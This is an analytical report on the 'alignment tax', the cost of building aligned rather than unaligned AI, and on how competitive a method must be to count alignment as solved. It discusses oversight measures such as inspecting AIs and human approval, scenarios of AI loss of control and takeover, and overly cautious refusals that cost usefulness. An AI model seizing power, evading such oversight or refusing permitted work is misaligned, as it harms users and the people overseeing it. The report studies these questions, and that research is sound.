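# Low alignment tax as a condition for counting AI alignment as solved

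## What an alignment tax is and why it matters for calling alignment solved

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system do what its developers and users intend, and especially ensuring that a very capable system does not seek power against their wishes. An alignment tax (sometimes called a "safety tax") is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. They may spend more money or staff time, release the system later, or end up with one that is worse at its job.

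Paul Christiano, whose 2019 talk popularized the term, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the introduction to his 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. He uses a modest definition of alignment, under which a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned system can still misread an instruction or lack the skill for a hard task, as a loyal new employee can, but a system that has the skill and uses it for something else is not aligned.

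The alignment tax would fall mainly on the frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China, DeepSeek and several others build similar models. Training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million, according to an estimate in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). These companies compete for the same customers and watch each other's releases closely, so rivals can exploit any alignment tax that only one company bears.

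### Why an aligned system might cost more

In theory, alignment carries a tax because any added requirement narrows a developer's options. A company that wants only the most capable system can pick any design and training method, while one that also wants the system to be trustworthy has to rule some out or check them first. This argument doesn't establish how large the tax is. Alignment may also be part of what makes a system useful, since few people will pay for an assistant that ignores them. Kornai and colleagues, in a 2023 paper quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, even claim a "safety dividend" for their own proposal, under which more rational systems would be both more capable and safer.

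Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, made a much more specific argument that alignment takes extra time in *aligning adds time* (2017). He imagines two projects with the same ideas about how to build advanced AI and similar computing resources. The careful project hurries where it can, but keeps its chance of success above 25 percent. The reckless project takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50 percent more time from start to finish, or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one would take at least three. If the reckless project takes six years, the careful one would take at least eight, because the minimum added time is capped at two years.

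Yudkowsky's evidence is a set of comparisons with other kinds of work. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, so its builders do an extraordinary amount of checking beforehand. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at what Yudkowsky puts at 100 times the usual cost per line. Operating on a person probably takes surgeons at least 50% longer than operating on a large plant of similar complexity would if it were acceptable to kill a tenth of the plants. In each case failure would have serious consequences, and often nobody can rehearse under real conditions.

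Yudkowsky then lists where the time would go in an AI project:

- The developers might build a separate AI to inspect the main one, and train it on different data.
- They might require a person to approve every major action, in which case the system can go no faster than the people approving.
- They might refuse to run the system on rented cloud servers, because they do not trust the cloud company with the code.
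- They would stop work and investigate when the system did something strange, where a hastier team would try patches until it seemed to run again.

He adds that the developers do not know in advance where the weak points are, so they cannot protect only those and have to overbuild everything.

This is a good argument that an alignment tax exists but a weak one about its size. The 50 percent figure is Yudkowsky's judgement from analogies to fields with unusually strict safety demands. The reckless project is also an extreme comparison, because a real company has customers and a legal department and will take some precautions. Some of the precautions he lists assume that engineers build the AI from parts they understand and keep large neural networks out of the sensitive places. Today's leading models are entirely large neural networks, so that precaution is no longer practical. The inspecting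 AI, the human approval and the longer tests still apply to current systems, and any of them could add a lot to the tax.

### No tax, total tax, and the range between

The word "tax" can mislead, according to the entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment. An alignment tax includes more than financial cost, and no government collects it. The entry explains the idea through its two extremes.

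If there is no alignment tax, a developer loses no performance by aligning a system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned version. This holds even for developers with bad aims, because alignment here means that the system does what its operators intend, and they want that too. If the tax is total ("Max Tax" on LessWrong), aligning the system makes it useless. The developer must then either deploy an unaligned system or go without AI, so alignment is impossible for practical purposes.

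A simple fraction puts both on one scale. Suppose that, for the same spending, a developer could get value *U* from the best unaligned system and value *A* from the best aligned one. The tax as a share of what the developer could have had is

$$t = \frac{U - A}{U}$$

which is 0 when there is no tax and 1 when the tax is total. If the unaligned system could handle 1,000 customer requests an hour and the aligned one handles 900, then *t* is 0.1, or 10 percent. (The numbers are invented, and real costs do not all reduce to a single unit this neatly.) LessWrong's contributors expect the truth to lie somewhere between the extremes. That is also where the concept becomes interesting, because at 10 percent some developers would pay and others would not, and the outcome depends on who they are and whom they are competing with.

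Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean only lost capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. This formula doesn't measure how safe the model became, so a training method that did almost nothing would show almost no tax. The definition in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing a safety target and counting the capability lost in reaching it. Both definitions leave out delay and staff time. A company whose model keeps its full test score but comes out a year after its rivals' has no alignment tax by either measure, yet it may well have lost the market. We therefore need the broader meaning to judge whether developers will use a method.

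### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "alignment tax" that Wiktionary records is in Christiano's talk "Current work in AI alignment", given at the 2019 San Francisco meeting of EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky, who had compared the careful and the reckless project two years earlier but had written only about time. Christiano generalized the idea. He might have to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is more competent or intelligent, and the tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

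He published the main slide of the talk that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). It divides making AI go well into three parts: making AI aligned, making it competent, and coping with its effects on the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under the post that the tax appears only in the branch for alignment. This makes sense because work that makes a model more accurate or skilful also improves the product, so developers have commercial reasons to do it anyway. Shah also agreed with the priority this gives alignment. He hoped that a powerful system with the right motives would check with people before taking any unusual and irreversible step, so that flaws in its other abilities would matter less.

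### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. The relevant actors can pay it, or researchers can reduce it.

Paying the alignment tax means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, mentions two ways to bring this about. One is to persuade individual actors to pay. The other is to help groups coordinate, which matters when each member would pay if the rest did but fears being the only one. Much AI policy work falls into one of these two categories, even when the people doing it would not describe it that way.

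Christiano described two ways that research can reduce the alignment tax. The first is to take a kind of AI that seems easier to align and make it more capable, so that it catches up with the alternatives. His example was a system that reasons from beliefs a person can read, as opposed to an opaque black box optimised by a training process. He associated this approach with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The second is to start from the algorithms that developers already use and look for aligned versions with a low tax. Most alignment research at the large companies is now of this second type, because black-box systems have become so much more capable than the others.

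How low does the tax have to go? The LessWrong entry gives a target, and the target isn't zero: the aligned version should cost little enough extra that the developers would be willing to pay. This ties the two responses together. If *T* is the tax and *W* is the most that developers are willing to bear, then they will use the method when

$$T \le W$$

Research lowers *T*, while persuasion, agreements and laws can raise *W*. A method could therefore go from useless to standard practice without anyone improving it, if a government or an industry agreement raised *W* far enough. It could also fall out of use if a new rival appeared and developers felt they could accept only a smaller tax.

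### The view that a costly method is no solution

This report examines the view that a method which works but has too high an alignment tax does not solve alignment, because competing developers will not use it.

Ouyang and colleagues, in the 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, wrote that they wanted a procedure without an alignment tax, since a tax gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned (quoted in Wiktionary). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the stronger claim that the actors in the race between the United States and China are already choosing to minimise the tax for the sake of speed. Its example is that major AI companies have shut down safety teams. This is fairly thin evidence, because a company can close a team and move the work elsewhere, and the closure alone does not show how much the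 company spent on that work before or afterwards.

One rule on Yudkowsky's list requires a person to approve every major action. Suppose it works perfectly. If only one company in the world could build advanced AI, that company could adopt the rule, accept a slow system, and reasonably say that its AI was under control. But if it had three competitors, each six months behind and none using the rule, customers who wanted speed would go to them. The company could then drop the rule, or keep it while less careful systems did most of the work in the economy. On the view under examination, the same method solves alignment in the first case but not in the second.

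That is an odd property for a solution to have, and one might object that it confuses a technical problem with a political one. On this view, the researchers who found the rule solved alignment, and persuading people to use it is somebody else's job. Part of the disagreement is over the word "solved", which can mean that a working technique exists or that the world is safe from the danger the technique was meant to remove. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* leans toward the second meaning, since its definition begins with having avoided a bad form of AI takeover. The choice of meaning affects what people work on, because someone who counts the slow rule as a solution will turn next to lawmakers instead of looking for a faster rule.

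Even a reader who accepts the view needs to know how large a tax is too large. A rich company could absorb a 10 percent increase in computing costs out of its ordinary budget, but any company's customers would notice if its system had to wait for human approval. How long the tax lasts also matters. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could spend three of those months on alignment work and still release first, but a tax that recurs every day the system runs will outlast any lead.

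If the law required every developer to accept the same alignment tax, none would lose customers to a rival by accepting it, and a method that no company would adopt alone might become practical for all of them. This only works on developers within the law's jurisdiction, and many of the people in this debate worry about a race between companies in two countries with separate legislatures.

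## The kinds of alignment tax and how to measure them

Expressing the alignment tax as a single number requires converting lost capability, money and time into a common unit. It also requires choosing a baseline to compare the aligned system with, and this choice can affect whether there appears to be a tax at all.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, separated three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23.

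A *performance tax* is capability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. More people adopted its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions. Leike admits this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

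A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on aligning a model, such as researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. Leike's rough guess is that this work cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so a development tax can become a smaller share of the total cost as models grow.

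A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a pretrained model (one that has only learned to predict text) and a version aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, this took OpenAI about nine months. Staff had to collect example answers, train on them, collect people's comparisons of the new model's answers, train again and evaluate the result. OpenAI later cut the time to about three months by reusing code and data. Leike didn't expect such savings to carry over to much more capable models, because people will struggle to judge those models' work and developers will need new methods.

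*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) accounts for development taxes by measuring the safety tax as both lost general capability and difficulty of implementation. Its method adds synthetic text to developers' existing training data and needs no new algorithm or model design. A method with the same test scores would have a higher tax if it forced a company to rebuild its training software.

Leike's list also doesn't settle how to count spending that serves both alignment and the product. A company that wants to sell a chatbot would pay people to rate its answers even if it had no interest in safety, because the ratings make the product better, so it's debatable how much of that expense counts as alignment tax.

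### Competitiveness instead of tax

Two researchers drew up similar lists in 2020, though they were asking what makes an AI system win or lose against others. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and operate, and date-competitive if its makers can build it as soon as the others or not much later.

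Kokotajlo separates these kinds of tax because which one matters most depends on how the future unfolds. Suppose the first AI system to reach some level of ability then improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, would lose. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over several decades, a 100-day delay would hardly matter, and the most popular designs would be those with the best mix of price and performance. He also imagines a decade of political manoeuvring between powerful factions, in which the faction with the cleverest AI advisers would win, almost regardless of what the advisers cost.

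An alignment method can therefore look good in one future and hopeless in another. Kokotajlo's example is training the most advanced AI systems to have human values. He thought this would be slow to get right but would sacrifice little cost or performance, which suits the gradual scenario and is a bad fit for the sudden one. (He called these judgements "hot takes".)

Two months later, Hubinger (2020) used only two categories in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing its whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill. One of the eleven proposals trains a model to imitate a person who can consult earlier copies of the model, and has an overseer inspect each new version for signs of deception.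 This proposal would not be training-competitive if hardly any version passed inspection, or performance-competitive if some problems need an insight that people can't reach by splitting the work into smaller questions.

The lists overlap a good deal, but they disagree about where some costs belong:

| What the developer suffers | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does its job less well | performance tax | performance | performance |
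| The system costs more to build | development tax | cost | training |
| The system costs more to run | performance tax, converted into computation | cost | in neither definition |
| The system comes out later | time-to-deployment tax | date | training |

Running costs are the main gap. In comments on the forum copy of AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Hubinger suggested that his training category roughly combines Kokotajlo's cost and date. Kokotajlo replied that this works only if running costs are unimportant, and he expected these to affect control of the future much less than the cost of creating the system would. That expectation looks less safe now that leading models do a lot of extra computation before each answer.

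Hubinger's training category also depends on who is using the method, since the same training procedure could be practical for a team with a year's lead but not for one with a month's lead. Leike's taxes don't change with the developer's lead, so they are better for describing a method, while Hubinger's test comes closer to showing whether anyone would use it. Kokotajlo later wrote that he somewhat preferred Leike's list to his own.

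### Extra computation as a common unit

In the same comments on the AI Impacts post, Christiano doubted that cost and performance needed separate categories. He said that a developer can usually trade one for the other, so he thinks of a system as "competitive with X% overhead". Kokotajlo objected that the exchange rate varies too much. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in his gradual scenario, but to one percent in the struggle between factions.

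Leike proposed a way to measure the exchange rate for a particular task. If alignment lowers a model's performance on the task, the developer can often recover the lost performance by using more inference computation, which is the computation used to run the trained model. If the aligned model needs *T* percent more inference computation to match the unaligned model, the tax is *T* percent.

A simple way to spend more is to have the model generate several answers and keep the best. Always generating two answers doubles the computation, which is a 100 percent tax. Leike's other example is a model that needs four answers on 10 percent of its tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10 percent and got a tax of 40 percent. A reader pointed out the mistake under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post about the article. The model still generates one answer for the remaining 90 percent of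 tasks, so the total is

$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.3$$

times the original computation, and the tax is 30 percent. In general, a model that needs *n* answers on a share *p* of equally expensive tasks has a tax of *p*(*n* − 1), since the first answer was needed anyway.

This unit can rank methods differently from a loss of test score. Imagine that alignment lowers a model's success rate from 75 to 50 percent. If its attempts are independent and the developer can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, two attempts succeed 75 percent of the time, so the tax is 100 percent. Now imagine a fall from 99 to 90 percent. Two attempts succeed 99 percent of the time, and the tax is again 100 percent, although the model lost 9 points instead of 25. (These are invented numbers.)

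Often the developer can't reliably pick out the right answer, and checking takes computation too, so the true tax will be higher. Some losses can't be recovered with any number of attempts. If a model refuses every question about a certain branch of chemistry, its tax there is infinite by Leike's measure, even if few customers ever notice.

Another option is to measure everything in money. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* counts something as a tax if a company expects it to help align very powerful AI but to hurt profits over the next 3 to 12 months. This definition covers delays and staff costs as well as lost performance. It is also close to how a company might decide, but it requires a profit forecast, and safety work that becomes profitable only after two years still counts as a tax.

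### Turning an overhead into a delay

Time is often the most useful unit for measuring the alignment tax on competing developers, because people usually describe a company's lead in months. We can convert extra training computation into months if we know how fast the field is moving.

The conversion uses *effective compute*, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Suppose that effective compute at the leading companies grows by a factor *g* every year. A careful company has the same budget as a reckless one, but its alignment method needs 1 + *t* times as much computation to reach any given level of capability. When the reckless company reaches a new level, the careful company is short by a factor of 1 + *t*. It reaches the same level *d* years later, once growth has made up the difference:

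$$g^d = 1 + t \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{\ln(1+t)}{\ln g}$$

The growth rates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, close to a threefold gain per year. Multiplying 5 by 3 gives *g* = 15. An overhead of 10 percent then causes a delay of about 13 days, an overhead of 100 percent about 93 days, and an overhead of 900 percent (ten times the computation) about 310 days. These delays are calculated from the growth rates, and Epoch AI has not published them.

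The figure of 5 is fairly solid. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, and across that range the delay for a 100 percent overhead varies only between about 88 and 102 days. The figure of 3 is much less certain. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, based on how quickly later models match an existing capability with less computation.

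| Yearly growth (computation × software) | *g* | 10% overhead | 100% overhead | 900% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 2, low end of Ho's range | 10 | 15 days | 110 days | 365 days |
| 5 × 3, earlier Epoch AI estimate | 15 | 13 days | 93 days | 310 days |
| 5 × 10, Ho's best guess | 50 | 9 days | 65 days | 215 days |
| 5 × 60, MIRI | 300 | 6 days | 44 days | 147 days |

Raising software progress from 3 to 60 times a year only about halves the delay, because the delay is inversely proportional to the logarithm of *g*. The same overhead would cause a longer delay in a slower field. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each further tenfold increase in computation adds about a year to the time a project needs. If growth in training computation slowed from fivefold to twofold a year while software kept improving threefold, an overhead that doubled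 the computation needed would cause a delay of about 141 days.

Ho also raises a problem with multiplying the two rates. He suspects that much of the measured software progress comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. A company that loses half its usable computation would also lose some of the benefit of those innovations. In the extreme case, where all software progress is of this kind, only growth in computation closes the gap, and a 100 percent overhead causes a delay of 157 days.

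Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the overhead, very large overheads are also less hopeless than they sound. Vivek Hebbar, in a short note for a debate about the alignment tax, treats an overhead between 1 percent and 100 times as a tax, and one of 2 to 25 orders of magnitude as a sign that alignment isn't solved yet. At *g* = 15, an overhead of 1 percent means a delay of a little over a day, and a hundredfold increase means about 20 months. Twenty-five orders of magnitude would take 21 years if growth continued at that pace, which seems very unlikely.

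The formula covers only training overheads. If the extra cost comes from running the system, the careful company can release on the same day as its rival but has to charge more or earn less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of given ability by a factor of about 3 per year. At that rate, a company with a 100 percent running overhead would reach its rival's present cost after about 230 days, but by then the rival's cost would have halved too. Expressing a running cost as a number of days therefore hides the fact that customers can always get the same thing elsewhere for half the price.

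The formula also fails when alignment needs serial time, for steps that must happen one after another. If a company insists on six months of supervised trials before release, the tax is six months, however fast computation grows. Yudkowsky's estimate in *aligning adds time* is in serial time for this reason, and no figure for computing overhead would capture it. Adding researchers may not help much either. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report summarized on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that even millions of automated researchers could get stuck on dividing up their work and combining the results.

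### The baseline problem

All of these measures compare the aligned system with a baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the raw pretrained model, which is convenient because the developer already has it. Alignment often appears to have no tax by this comparison, or a negative one, meaning that the aligned system does better. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size. In one comparison, people even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raw models are awkward to use because they continue a text instead of responding to the request.

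An alignment tax is *negative* when alignment makes a system more useful than the unaligned alternative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, gives GPT-4 as an example, since it is far more useful and far more aligned than its raw version. The post's main evidence is that all the leading companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards answers that people prefer), including companies that seem to care little about safety.

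Some definitions rule out a negative tax, where safety training improves general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the safety tax as the general performance that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice.

A commenter on the negative-tax post made a better objection. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and also teaches it to avoid harm, but a developer could ask the raters to reward only helpfulness. The commenter thought this would probably improve the model's capabilities. If so, human feedback as a whole has a negative tax compared with the raw model, but the part that prevents harm has a positive tax compared with a model trained only to help. The post's authors replied that refusals are a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version. This is probably true,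 but it doesn't show that refusals carry no tax.

Researchers can estimate the alignment tax from refusals more accurately by changing the baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares each finished model with a copy from which the researchers removed the tendency to refuse. The copy keeps most of its other abilities, including its learned ability to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't count the model's helpfulness as a benefit of safety training.

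A developer might also compare its system with a rival's product, as customers do, but the difference would also reflect everything else that separates the companies, such as data and engineering talent. Or the developer could compare its system with the best unsafe one that anyone could build for the same money, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's reckless project would produce. If the builders of that system can use any technique from alignment research and leave out the parts that only serve safety, the tax can't be negative, because they could always copy the aligned system if nothing better were available.

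Suppose that an aligned model completes 80 of every 100 customer requests. Using the formula from the previous section, (*U* − *A*)/*U*, with invented numbers for the alternatives:

| Baseline | Requests completed (*U*) | Tax on the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40 | −100% |
| Rival's product | 82 | 2% |
| Same model trained only to help | 85 | 6% |
| Best unsafe system for the same money | 100 | 20% |

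Every row uses the same alignment method. The measured tax also depends on the choice of test, even with a single baseline. InstructGPT did somewhat worse than the raw GPT-3 on standard tests of translation and question answering, so its tax was positive on those tests, but it was negative when customers were the judges.

The useful baseline for the argument from competition is whatever a developer or its rival could release instead. Hardly any company would sell a raw pretrained model to the public as an assistant, so a negative tax measured against one is weak evidence of whether a company would gain by removing its model's refusals or skipping the last month of safety testing. The best unsafe system is closer to what people fear from a reckless rival, but people can only guess at its performance until somebody builds it.

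## What "solved" means and how much competitiveness it includes

People disagree about how large the alignment tax can be before a method stops counting as a solution, so a company could measure its tax exactly and still not know whether it had solved alignment. Some definitions set no limit. Others allow only a tiny tax, or one that shrinks as AI systems become more powerful.

### Know-how at any price

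The weakest definition requires only that someone knows how to build an aligned system. It has to include a minimum level of capability to be meaningful because, as Christiano once pointed out, anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. Even if the aligned system must be as capable as the best unaligned one, a method still qualifies if it needs a thousand times the computation or takes forty years.

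Mathematicians use "solved" in roughly this way. A proof settles a question even if it runs to 500 pages and nobody ever applies it. Knowing how to align AI would be a big advance, because researchers can't yet show that any method would work on systems much more capable than the people overseeing them. But we still wouldn't know whether developers would use the method.

### Carlsmith's definition

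Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has also written a report on the risk from power-seeking AI, sets a higher standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, published in February 2025. He is concerned with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task. Alignment is solved, in his sense, when four conditions hold:

- **Safety:** no loss of control has happened. In a loss of control, AI systems acting against the intentions of their users and designers end up with most of the power, and people are sidelined or dead.
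- **Benefits:** some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases and much faster science.
- **Creation:** somebody has built superintelligent AI agents, which make and carry out plans of their own.
- **Elicitation:** people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, as fully as if the agents were trying their hardest.

The word "main" leaves some room for an alignment tax. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, an earlier version of the essay, Carlsmith says he wants to allow for trade-offs such as some delay or AI systems that run 10 percent slower. In the 2025 essay, he says that if safety required a thousandfold slowdown whenever the system was running, this would be "a very serious cost" that could quickly compromise the Benefits condition. He doesn't say where the limit falls between these two slowdowns.

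It probably depends on the task. Suppose that a new cancer drug takes a superintelligent system one week of thinking, followed by five years of clinical trials. If the system were ten times slower, the drug would arrive nine weeks later, which hardly matters next to five years. If it were a thousand times slower, the thinking alone would take 19 years. (I.e. the tolerable tax is larger when something other than thinking is the bottleneck. The numbers are invented, but Carlsmith makes the general point about slow experiments.)

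The thousandfold slowdown is a failure of what he calls deployment competitiveness, which concerns the time and other resources needed to use a safe system. Development competitiveness concerns the resources needed to create one. A high development tax interferes less with the Benefits condition, because a company that spends two extra years building a safe system can still end up with a fast one.

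### Avoiding, handling and solving

Carlsmith thinks people could escape a loss of control without solving the alignment problem. They *avoid* the problem if they don't build superintelligent agents, which is the situation today. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. For example, they might trust the agents only with mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment.

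| | Superintelligent agents exist | People can safely use their main abilities | People have access to the main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | no | – | possibly, by other means |
| Handling | yes | no | possibly, by other means |
| Solving | yes | yes | yes |

The "other means" include narrow AI systems, large numbers of fast AI agents that are only somewhat smarter than people, and biologically enhanced humans. Carlsmith calls it "victory" when people get both safety and the main benefits, by whatever route. If they stay safe but give up some of the main benefits, he calls it "costly non-failure".

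A method's alignment tax can be too high for it to solve the problem, but the method can still be worth using. If human approval of every action made superintelligent agents too slow for most work, people could use them for a few important tasks and get the agents' other benefits from simpler systems. By Carlsmith's definitions, they would have handled the problem, and perhaps won a victory. He would also accept costly non-failure if necessary.

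### Adequately competitive safety

None of the four conditions mentions rivals, but Carlsmith thinks one of them already includes a requirement about competition. He calls safety *adequately competitive* if the alignment tax is low enough that, given the actual competitors, no loss of control results.

This follows from the Safety condition because that condition covers the whole world rather than one company's product. Suppose a careful developer has a safe method, but it is so slow that a careless rival builds an unaligned superintelligence first, and that system takes over. This is a loss of control, so the Safety condition has failed even though the careful developer's AI never misbehaved. If the condition holds, the careful developer's tax can't have been high enough to let this happen.

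The drawback is that adequacy is hard to check in advance, because a developer can't learn from testing its own system how far behind its rivals are or how many risks they will take. The standard also sets no fixed limit on the tax. Even an enormous tax would be adequate if all the rivals were cautious or a treaty stopped them.

Carlsmith nevertheless says that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent a loss of control later on. This sounds like a contradiction, but the two claims concern different periods. His definition requires that no loss of control has happened *by the time* somebody gains safe access to superintelligence. It doesn't cover the following decades, or even the following month. He mentions several ways in which the solution might come too late:

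- A rogue AI may already be loose.
- The developer with the solution may have too little power compared with its more reckless rivals.
- The race may still be going on, and the solution may be too costly to keep up as everyone builds more capable systems.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* pressed this last worry, asking what would stop someone else from making a wild superintelligence if one developer has a tame one. The reader thought the only answer was to take over the world anyway, either with a human regime that regulates or bans all unsafe AI or with the tame superintelligence in charge.

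Carlsmith's answer is less drastic. Whoever solves the problem gets safe, superintelligent help, and could use it to align the next generation of systems, negotiate with competitors or deal with reckless ones. The help might also lower the tax. He leaves the outcome out of his definition, partly to keep to the technical side of alignment and partly because some ways of stabilising the world, such as a lot of top-down control, are themselves frightening. This seems a reasonable way to limit an essay's subject. But if racing continues, we could call alignment solved under this definition and lose control days later, which is a good reason to want a standard that covers a longer period.

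### Fully competitive safety

*Fully competitive safety* is a very demanding standard of this kind. It requires that developers be able to scale safely to the most powerful AI agents physically possible while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals. The alignment tax would have to be extremely low at every step.

Carlsmith rejects this as a requirement, mainly because it is more than we need. The tax only has to be low enough to compete with the rivals that actually exist. He also argues that almost all of them have reason to fear a loss of control, since a company or government that loses control of its AI loses its power along with everyone else. Giving a reckless rival better information about the danger, or sharing safety techniques with it, could therefore make it more careful.

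The exception is anyone who wants the most powerful AI possible and doesn't care what it values. Even then, Carlsmith suggests, the resulting systems might care about their own successors' values and slow down for their own reasons, though this is quite speculative.

The argument about sharing is better, but it works only for some kinds of tax. If a safety method took years of research to develop, the developer can share the results and save its rivals nearly all of that work. Sharing doesn't remove the tax when the method makes every system run at half speed, because rivals' systems will slow down just as much.

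Carlsmith's other reason is that he doesn't think people can usefully plan now for the most powerful possible systems. Superintelligent assistants would be much better placed to work out how to go further safely, and if they tried their hardest and failed, people wouldn't have succeeded either.

### A tax that shrinks towards zero

Christiano's standard is about how the tax changes as AI improves. His slides for the talk *Scalable AI control* (2017) start from a "benchmark" AI, meaning whatever kind of system works best. He wanted an aligned version that is nearly as efficient, so that nobody has an incentive to skimp on alignment, and he wanted the gap to stay small as the ingredients of AI improve.

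In the same period he gave a more exact criterion. He would consider an alignment strategy a success if the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead falls as AI systems become more powerful, and converges to zero. If *C* is everything a developer would spend on an unaligned system, and *S* is the extra spending on alignment, this means that

$$\frac{S}{C+S} \to 0 \quad\text{as } C \text{ grows}$$

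Suppose alignment adds a flat $50 million to the cost of any system. Its share of the total is 33 percent for a system that would otherwise cost $100 million, and 0.5 percent for one that would otherwise cost $10 billion. This method passes because the share shrinks toward zero as systems get more expensive. *S* can also grow, as long as it grows more slowly than *C*. But a method that always adds 10 percent fails, because its share is 9.1 percent at every size.

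Christiano's *AI control on cheap* sketches one way the share could fall. People would check an AI's decisions very thoroughly, perhaps spending hours on a choice that the AI made in a minute and consulting AI assistants hundreds of times. They would do this only to produce training data, so the trained system would act immediately, with no overhead.

They wouldn't even have to check most of the training. On every attempt the AI receives a cheap automatic score *R*, such as the money it earned. On a small random fraction ε of attempts, overseers also work out a careful score *A*, and the AI receives a correction of (*A* − *R*)/ε. Its average reward is then

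$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A - R}{\varepsilon} = A$$

which is what it would have been if the overseers had checked everything. If a careful check costs 100 times as much as an attempt, checking one attempt in a thousand adds only 10 percent to the cost of training. The catch is that each correction is multiplied by a thousand, so training becomes very noisy unless the cheap score is usually close to the careful one.

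Christiano expected the number of checks to depend on how hard it is to learn what people approve of, not on how hard the task is. If he is right, harder tasks would need much more training but not many more checks, so the share would fall. He admitted this is "certainly not obvious", and the argument is informal.

His criterion is probably the strictest of the five, though it doesn't fit neatly on a scale. A constant tax of 1 percent fails it, though it would hardly lose anyone a race, while a tax that starts at 300 percent and shrinks slowly passes, though it might be ruinous for a decade. Christiano uses the criterion as a research target and doesn't claim that survival depends on it. In *AI control on cheap* he suspects it would be fine if aligned AI cost 10 percent more, or maybe even twice as much. He still prefers to aim for zero because he expects many designs with apparently minor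 inefficiencies to turn out completely impractical.

### Four test cases

The definitions come apart when we apply them to particular methods.

**A method that makes AI systems 10 percent slower** counts as know-how, and Carlsmith gives almost exactly this example of a drawback that his definition allows. A rival with unaligned systems gets about 11 percent more work from the same hardware (1/0.9). That advantage is rarely decisive, so the method is very likely to be adequately competitive. Whether it is fully competitive depends on what "extremely low" means. It fails Christiano's criterion if the slowdown never shrinks.

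Suppose only one developer knows an alignment method, and the method makes its AI systems ten times slower. A project that takes a rival one month would take this developer ten. If several rivals are racing ahead without the method, it is probably not adequately competitive unless the developer has a huge lead or the rivals hold back. By Carlsmith's definition, the developer could still solve the problem if it got safe access to the main benefits before anyone else lost control.

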